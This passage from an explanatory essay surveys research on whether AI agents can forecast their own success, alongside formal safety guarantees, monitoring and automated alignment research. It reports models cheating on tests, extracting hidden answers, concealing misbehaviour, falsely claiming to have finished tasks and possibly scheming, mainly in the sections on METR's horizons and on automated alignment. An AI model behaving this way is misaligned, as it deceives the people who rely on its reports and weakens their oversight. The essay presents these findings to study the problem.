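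Every one of these tests also takes the original request as the true intent, so *LHAW* has to discard some cases. If the original request is for all users aged 18 to 34 and the shortened one is for all users, an agent that lists everyone has done exactly what was asked, and *LHAW* doesn't count the shortened request as underspecified. But a real user can forget to mention the age limit, and then nothing in the request would prompt the agent to ask about it. The tasks with missing restrictions in *AM-Bench* are close to this situation, and no run succeeded on them. When a request looks complete, an agent's confidence therefore has to allow for how often people forget such restrictions, which none of these benchmarks measures.

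A user who forgot the age limit could supply it if asked, but someone who never thought about ages may not have an answer yet, like the people choosing a sweater in the previous section. When the user has no answer yet, Petridis and colleagues suggest that the agent produce a rough draft before it starts the long run. In the payroll example, the draft could be a finished payslip for one employee who worked overtime.

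## Agents that forecast their own success

The rule for when to ask depends on the agent's estimate of its chance of success if it goes ahead without asking. In the payroll example, that chance was 63%, and a question was worth 32 minutes of the user's time. If the agent had estimated 85%, the question would have seemed worth only 6 minutes, less than the ten-minute interruption, and the agent would have guessed the overtime rate. Researchers have tested such estimates mostly on programming tasks, where a computer can check the result.

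### One hundred repairs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the collection of software repairs that *LHAW* also used. The average repair changes 107 lines in about four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model forecast whether the attempt would succeed. Before the attempt, this copy could read the program's code but not run or change it. After the attempt, it reviewed the patch, or proposed changes. In a variant, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before forecasting.

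| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average forecast** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

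Every average forecast is at least 20 points too high. An agent that always stated its actual success rate would have had a better Brier score than any of these forecasts. For GPT, that score would be 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the forecasts made after the work and 0.31 for those made after looking for bugs.

Discrimination between successes and failures was weak, but 100 tasks are too few to measure how weak. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC after the work is 0.46 to 0.70, so GPT may have been guessing when it reviewed the patches, or it may have had a modest ability to spot good ones.

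All three models separated good attempts from bad ones slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. The differences are well within the margin of error, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest a reason. A finished patch that looks plausible may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecast chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer who saw the patch found its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

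Combining the models' predictions wouldn't have helped much. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Like the translators in an earlier section, the models agreed largely because they made the same mistake.

To test whether the models were overconfident because they favoured their own work, the researchers had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT estimated a 74% chance that its own patches would succeed and a 51% chance for Gemini's. But Gemini estimated 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's, so favouritism can't explain the overconfidence.

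### Doubts that don't track failure

An agent that could detect it was failing could stop early or call for help. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether agents can do this by asking them to forecast their success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Confidence mostly fell. GPT's average went from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%.

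Drops in confidence were almost useless for predicting the outcome, because confidence fell in successful runs too. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, so a rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped slightly more successful runs than failed ones. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but only because its average confidence moved closer to 35%. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

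Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the later two, though with only 22 successes the rise could be due to chance.

### Looking for bugs

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. Ordinary reviewers estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the failed patches. That share fell to 45% when reviewers were asked to look for bugs, and the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

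One patch for a library website was supposed to add a book's identifier from another catalogue to search results, but it failed. The patch added the identifier to the list of data that the search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the rest of the code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further, found that a later step would leave the identifier out of the result, and estimated 25%.

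Lower forecasts aren't always better informed, though. The forecasts started too high, so a reviewer could improve its calibration just by taking 12 points off each one. GPT did almost exactly this, lowering its forecasts by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. Claude's fell by 8 and 16, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two found real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant.

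### Calibrated, and still no help in choosing

If the only fault is that forecasts are too high, a program can correct them more cheaply than a second review can. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes, and replaces each new forecast with

1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where x is the original forecast, usually converted to log-odds. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Looking for bugs had only brought it down to 0.30.

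But the AUROC stayed at about 0.58. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as *a* is positive, so a bad patch that ranked above a good one still does.

Suppose the rescaled forecasts for 100 patches take only two values:

| Forecast | Patches | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 47 | 20 | 27 |
| 28% | 53 | 15 | 38 |

These forecasts are calibrated, because they match the actual success rates of 43% (20/47) and 28% (15/53). Their AUROC is 0.58. If a developer accepted only the patches in the first row, 57% of them would still be bad, and she would throw away 15 of the 35 good ones. She learns from the forecasts that most patches fail, which is useful, but she still has to check every patch.

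Rescaling also works only while the tasks and the agent remain similar to the old ones. Even then, the 0.01 result probably won't be repeated, because chance alone would typically move the success rate on a new set of 100 tasks by four or five percentage points.

### A test with broken tasks

The models in this study date from late 2025, and agents have improved quickly since. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the top score on the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At an 80% success rate, a model that still forecast about 75% would no longer be overconfident, even if it were no better at predicting which patches work. A formula fitted to adjust the agent's forecasts when it succeeded 35% of the time would now make them far too low.

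OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Software agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers counted 249 in a separate one. Some tests are too strict and reject correct fixes over details the task never specified, while others are too loose and pass incomplete fixes. Some task descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, so an agent fails for the same reason it would fail on an underspecified request.

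Some of the failures that Kaddour and colleagues recorded may therefore have been sound work. Suppose 30 of their 100 tasks were broken, and each model did sound work on all 30 but was recorded as failing them. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, while the forecasts they made after doing the work were 73%, 77% and 61%. Gemini would still be overconfident by 25 points, but GPT by only 8 and Claude by only 4.

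Wrong labels also hide discrimination. In the same extreme case, 30 of GPT's 65 failures would be good patches. If the reviewer rated them like the other good ones, its real AUROC would be

0.5 + 0.08 × 65/35 = 0.65

This is better than 0.58, but still not nearly good enough for deciding which patches to accept without reading them. The real effect is probably smaller, because agents also fail broken tasks for ordinary reasons, and some recorded successes are doubtful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

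### Paying for failed work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same overconfidence with other models and tasks. They first asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then made failure costly. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model had an even chance of being able to do each job, and after every contract it accepted, it learned how the job had turned out. With a probability of success p, a contract is worth

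p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

If a model forecasts a 70% chance of success, that implies an average profit of 40 cents per contract. If it accepts every contract, it makes nothing on average, because it fails half the time. A model that predicted exactly which contracts it could complete, and accepted only those, would make 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so their losses came mainly from errors in those forecasts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts after repeated failures, and its profit was about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it earned more by making better use of its existing ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Rescaling the forecasts could have the same effect for an agent that ranks tasks reasonably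 well but accepts too many. For the 100 patches in the table above, rescaling would only lead the agent to decline every contract, because neither group succeeds half the time.

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their own success after every tool call on 499 longer repair tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. At first they gained confidence faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose. Then confidence on the failing tasks caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

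Confidence fell during the work in one study and, for the Sonnet models, rose in the other. This may be because Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model check the run for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its forecast. The tasks also differed. Barkan and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen the problems in training.

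### Rewarding an honest forecast

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to forecast well. If it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess pays as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability q with each answer and scored both:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single forecast.

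Suppose the model says 80%. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and if it is wrong, the reward is 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. If the answer's real chance of being right is 60%, the average reward is

0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × (−0.64) = 0.32

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the agent would score 0.36 on average by forecasting 60% and 0.20 by forecasting 100%. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right and a forecast of q scores p² − (q − p)² on average. The best forecast is therefore q = p, which gives an average score of p², so an agent that forecasts honestly scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

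The second property is easy to lose. If the reward were only the forecasting score, a model could get full marks by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a 0% chance that it was correct. Adding a point for correct answers fixes this with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts. With the logarithmic score, an honest forecast of 50% would get an average reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a forecast of 0%.

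Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They trained another copy on mathematics.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions about paragraphs** | | |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Mathematics** | | |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
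| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| **Six unfamiliar sets of questions, after training on paragraphs** | | |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The training improved calibration and also discrimination, which rescaling can't improve. Without this training, telling the model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on paragraphs only from 0.37 to 0.34. But on unfamiliar questions, the trained model's forecasts were still off by 21 points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

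### Learning from how the whole task ended

A long task can fail even when an individual step is sensible, so Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. The agent tries each task several times, and when a run ends, every step in it gets the same label, success or failure. The program then scores the agent's confidence at each step against that label. If the agent said 80% at the third step of a run that failed, the Brier reward for that step is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If it said 30%, the reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

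The agent, again a small Qwen2.5 model, did household tasks in a simulated world described in text. It succeeded about 20% of the time both before and after training. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, and they cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

Much of that drop was due to learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of all steps came from successful runs, because the failed runs were longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

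The agent also learned something about individual tasks. In the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%. Looking only at early steps matters because a program can predict failure in a long run just by counting steps. In another part of the study, which used recorded runs, the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the trained confidence.

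Training made the agent better at telling which tasks it was likely to complete. When it tried the same household task several times and only some attempts worked, training didn't make it detectably better at identifying the successful ones. In a second text world, it did improve at this in the first few steps, but not over whole runs. Such training could therefore help a user decide whether to hand over a task, but would help less in judging whether a particular attempt worked. The evidence comes from small models in simple worlds where a program can check for success.

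### Reports on each instruction

The user can't tell from a single probability which part of a request the agent may have missed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more detailed self-report, called a confession, which the model writes as a separate text after answering. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, judges whether it met each one, and notes anything ambiguous.

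During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its 11-word opening sentence "(12)", then admitted in the confession that it hadn't kept to the word counts.

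OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. Like the error budgets for translation into logic, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how often a report of compliance is wrong. If the model had followed its instructions in half the cases and always reported that correctly, 4.4 of every 54.4 reports of compliance would be wrong, or 8%. If it had followed them in only a tenth of cases, 31% would be wrong.

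Nearly all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore least reliable for vague requests. A model that takes "old" to mean "superseded" can truthfully report that it removed all the old files. But the list of implicit instructions would show the user how the model had interpreted "old", and she could spot the mistake more easily there than in the folder. OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept and notes that it exposes bad behaviour without preventing it.

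### Forecasts from the length of the task

Another approach predicts an agent's success from how similar agents did on tasks of the same length, without using the agent's own self-assessment. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50% and 80% horizons as the lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages.

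With both horizons, we can estimate the chance of success on tasks of other lengths. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, and its log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at eight hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, which is three halvings shorter. Each halving therefore multiplies the odds by the cube root of 4, about 1.59. A two-hour task is two halvings shorter than eight hours, so its odds are 1.59², or about 2.5 to 1, which is a 72% chance of success.

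On the same curve, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

These forecasts avoid the agent's optimism about its own work, but they give all tasks of the same length the same chance of success. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of about 50% matches its average success rate on these tasks but is wrong for most of them individually.

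An agent's own forecast could in principle separate successes from failures. In the table of 100 patches, good patches were 1.38 times as likely as bad ones to get the higher rating. If a task's length suggests a 50% chance of success, the higher rating raises this to 58% and the lower one reduces it to 42%, assuming the ratings are as informative for these tasks as they were for the patches. The ratings would therefore add little to a prediction based on the task's length.

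METR's tasks are also well specified, so its curve doesn't account for the chance that the agent misread the request. Its estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, although neither model had changed.

### Three horizons for one model

The definition of success can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

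| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

For a job that would take an expert 40 hours, the chance of success is below 50% under the first estimate and above 50% under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

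For a user's request, counting cheating as failure seems closest to right. Someone who asks for a working program wouldn't accept one that only finds the answers to the test. But this standard is difficult to apply to vague requests, which often lack the rules that METR's tasks come with. METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

The usual rule also depends on catching the cheating, and METR found that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Undetected cheating counts as success, both in a horizon and in the past outcomes that a company might use to calibrate its agent's forecasts. If one in ten of those recorded successes were undetected cheating, an agent whose 80% forecasts looked perfectly calibrated would really succeed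 at only 72% of those tasks.

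## Proofs and probability bounds for whole systems

A forecast based on past results depends on the quality of the record. Some researchers would rather prove that an AI system will stay within set limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that work this way. It focuses mainly on preventing harm rather than completing tasks, but someone still has to turn words into mathematics before a proof can begin.

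### Three parts and a number

The guarantee comes from three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For each situation and action, it gives the probabilities of what could happen next, or a set of possible probabilities if the modellers are unsure.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the AI's way of choosing actions, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
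- A verifier is a program that calculates this number or a bound on it. The AI passes only if the result is in a permitted range.

The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can bound the effects of the network's outputs. People don't have to follow the proof either, because a few hundred lines of code can check it, even though finding it is hard.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

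| | Low levels | Middle levels | Top levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved consistent with physics, or a guarantee that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | Human judges, or plain language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties, or logic with some learned concepts | Rules for everything people might want, in every context |
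| Verifier (0–10) | Tests of increasing thoroughness | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proven bound on the probability of failure, short enough for people to read |

By their account, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where we at least know how much the search has left uncovered. But a system can be near the top of one scale and the bottom of another. If a language model interprets a request written in ordinary words, the specification is at level 2, however good the verifier is.

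### From "keep the patients comfortable" to a formula

The paper's medical example is an agent that diagnoses diseases. Its specification asks for "precise and effective treatment recommendations", which is still a phrase and not a formula. To see how much work remains, suppose a doctor tells a system that adjusts pain relief on a hospital ward overnight to "keep the patients comfortable". Before a verifier can start, a person has to settle at least these points:

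| Question | One possible answer | What the answer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients? | Those who can report their pain | Unconscious patients |
| What counts as comfort? | The patient's own pain score, from 0 to 10 | Nausea, thirst and fear |
| Where is the cutoff? | A score of 3 or lower | A patient who would accept 4 to stay alert |
| What does "keep" mean? | Back to 3 within 30 minutes | Many short bouts of pain |
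| What did the doctor leave unsaid? | Breathing must not fall below ten breaths a minute | Confusion the next morning |
| How much risk is acceptable? | 5% for pain, 0.1% for breathing | Patients who would choose differently |

The result is a formula that a machine can check: with at least 95% probability, every score above 3 falls to 3 or lower within 30 minutes, and with at least 99.9% probability, nobody's breathing drops below the limit. The remaining work is technical, though not easy.

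This formula is too loose. A sleeping patient doesn't report any pain, so a system could satisfy the first rule by sedating everyone as deeply as the breathing limit allows. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that the specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning. They also acknowledge that "harm" is vague.

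They suggest several ways to write better specifications. One is to learn the specification from data, such as doctors' past decisions, but even unlimited data can fit several goals, and people usually can't read the learned goal. Another is to write rules that are too strict, so that obeying them is enough for safety, though some safe actions may break them. AI systems could also propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ, much as TiCoder does with programs. Or the verifier could work with several specifications at once, like the planners that assign a probability to each possible goal.

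All of these still rest on human judgement. If an AI system finds that two formulas differ on whether to wake a sleeping patient to ask about pain, a person has to decide which is right. The paper also calls for collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, because that is a choice about values, which data about morphine can't settle.

### When the world model is wrong

A proof applies to the model, so its value depends on how well the model matches the ward. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If the system provably meets the specification in the model, it does so in reality with a probability of at least

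(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the ward system makes a decision every five minutes, that is 144 steps in a 12-hour night and 2,016 in a full week:

| Chance per step that the model is wrong | One night | One week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 82% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 98% |

These are lower bounds, since an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. The paper suggests approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes again. This makes each proof easier, but fourteen consecutive half-day approvals still give a bound of 13% for the week in the first row. That bound improves only if the checks between approvals find and fix errors in the model.

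The value of ε has to be estimated by testing. By the 3/n rule, showing that ε is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent steps, with the model right in all of them. One patient would provide that many steps in about ten days, but they would be far from independent. The proof therefore still depends on testing, though much of that testing is now of the model instead of the AI.

Patients and nurses are especially hard to predict. The paper proposes a model that lists everything a person might do, without probabilities, and a proof that covers every case. This is safe but can be too strict. If the list includes a patient who refuses every dose, no system can guarantee that patient's comfort.

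### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for a bound on the chance of harm under the true theory of the world, without knowing which theory that is or relying on a single world model.

The problem is like that of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the others may outweigh the member who correctly foresees harm. If it uses the most pessimistic forecast, the true risk can't be higher than that forecast, but one member with a far-fetched theory could block everything. The method therefore considers only theories that remain plausible given the data.

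Suppose the ward system is considering a larger dose of morphine for one patient, and has four theories about how she will react:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the dose causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sensitivity | 60% | 1% |
| Slightly raised sensitivity | 25% | 2% |
| Her kidneys clear the drug slowly | 10% | 20% |
| She has undiagnosed sleep apnoea | 5% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 5.6%. The cautious method keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones. If α is 0.1, the kidney theory stays, because 10% is more than a tenth of 95%. The apnoea theory goes, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the remaining theories, which is 20%. If α is 0.04, the apnoea theory stays too and the bound is 50%. A hospital that blocked any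 dose with a risk above 10% would allow this dose if it used the average, but block it if it used either bound.

The guarantee depends on the true theory's starting probability. The chance that this probability ever falls below δ times its starting value as data comes in is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times the starting value, the true theory stays on the list permanently with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound holds throughout. For 95% confidence and a true theory that started at 10%, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and neither value of α in the example is small enough.

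With more theories, each tends to start with a lower probability, so α has to be smaller and the system more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so 95% confidence would require an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions and the player often died. At values in between, the safeguard did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this test, the method seems to have offered a strong guarantee only when it blocked almost every action.

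A limit on the risk of each action also lets the total risk accumulate over many actions. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the player would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 turns.

The mathematics assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the system can calculate the probabilities, which takes an enormous amount of computation for realistic theories. If the agent can tamper with the records of harm, the data will come to favour a theory of what gets recorded over a theory of what happens. The cautious list can keep both theories until the first failure, so the system could try to avoid tampering.

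A vague request adds a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has specified what counts as harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the theories include different interpretations of those words. On the ward, one theory might count heavy sedation as harm and another might not. The cautious bound would be based on the stricter reading until the evidence made it implausible. But measurements of patients' breathing can't show whether the doctor would call sedation "comfortable", so that evidence would have to come from her. Bengio and colleagues list interpreting natural language among the open problems. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand, and suggest training a system to turn statements into formal variables with a probability for each interpretation.

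### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of scheme leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they had one, accurate data about a particular situation would be hard to get. On the ward, such data would include how one patient's kidneys are working tonight.

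Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. However, the AI's own model could be unreadable, and one that people can audit might be much cruder.

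Dickson also takes supporters to be promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of a British programme based on these ideas, answers that the specification can include a probability of harm. The aim is to put a number on the risk, which doesn't have to be zero. This answers Dickson's objection about promising perfection, but any error in the model can still make the number wrong.

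Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world, and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. This answers a reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the approach's supporters, who objects that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching to a backup system when the model turns out to be wrong. They also mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which a proof about software alone doesn't cover.

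Guarantees are hardest to defend for open-ended tasks. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a model of what people do with advice. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a specification that prevents an AI from exploiting human psychology. The commenter also asks what share of valuable work would remain if such AIs were restricted to tasks we can verify.

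The supporters' best examples are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These cases support proofs where people can state the requirement precisely, but they are little evidence that proofs would work for a request like keeping patients comfortable.

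### A British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple directed the programme, which had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

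In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities ARIA planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In the programme's new plan, published in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects will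 run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and better cybersecurity is urgently needed. Software also suits the method because a program, unlike a hospital ward full of patients, is already a formal object and can be modeled almost exactly.

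People still need to use judgement, even with better tools. Ammann writes that as AI agents take over the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore also funds work on helping people state their goals, showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions, and combining the preferences of everyone a system affects. In the ward example, this means helping people answer the six questions in the table well.

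### When nobody can reliably judge the result

A doctor can visit the ward in the morning and see how the patients are, but some requests have no such check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their more capable successors safe. People would in effect ask the agents to find out whether the next model is safe.

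An "overall safety assessment" would estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, because people will use it to decide whether to deploy the model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could be badly overconfident even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

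Deploying a possibly scheming model to check the assessment's calibration would be unsafe, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real question. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

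Combining pieces of evidence is difficult even if each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all support a model's safety but share an assumption. Suppose we start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 45% chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would be as likely as a safe one to get reassuring results in all ten papers. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would barely lower it.

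Human review helps less if training teaches agents to satisfy the reviewers. Suppose 10% of an agent's conclusions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. They reject 8% of all conclusions, and 2.2% of the ones they accept are wrong. Now suppose training shifts the errors towards those that people tend to miss, so reviewers catch only 20% of them. The agent appears to have improved because reviewers reject only 2% of its conclusions, but it is wrong as often as before, and 8.2% of the conclusions they accept are wrong.

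Current models already give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that on harder work, agents may make mistakes unlike any that people make, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. The paper gives reasons to expect this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

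Formal proofs wouldn't settle this, because judging whether a formula captures "not scheming" is a fuzzy task too.

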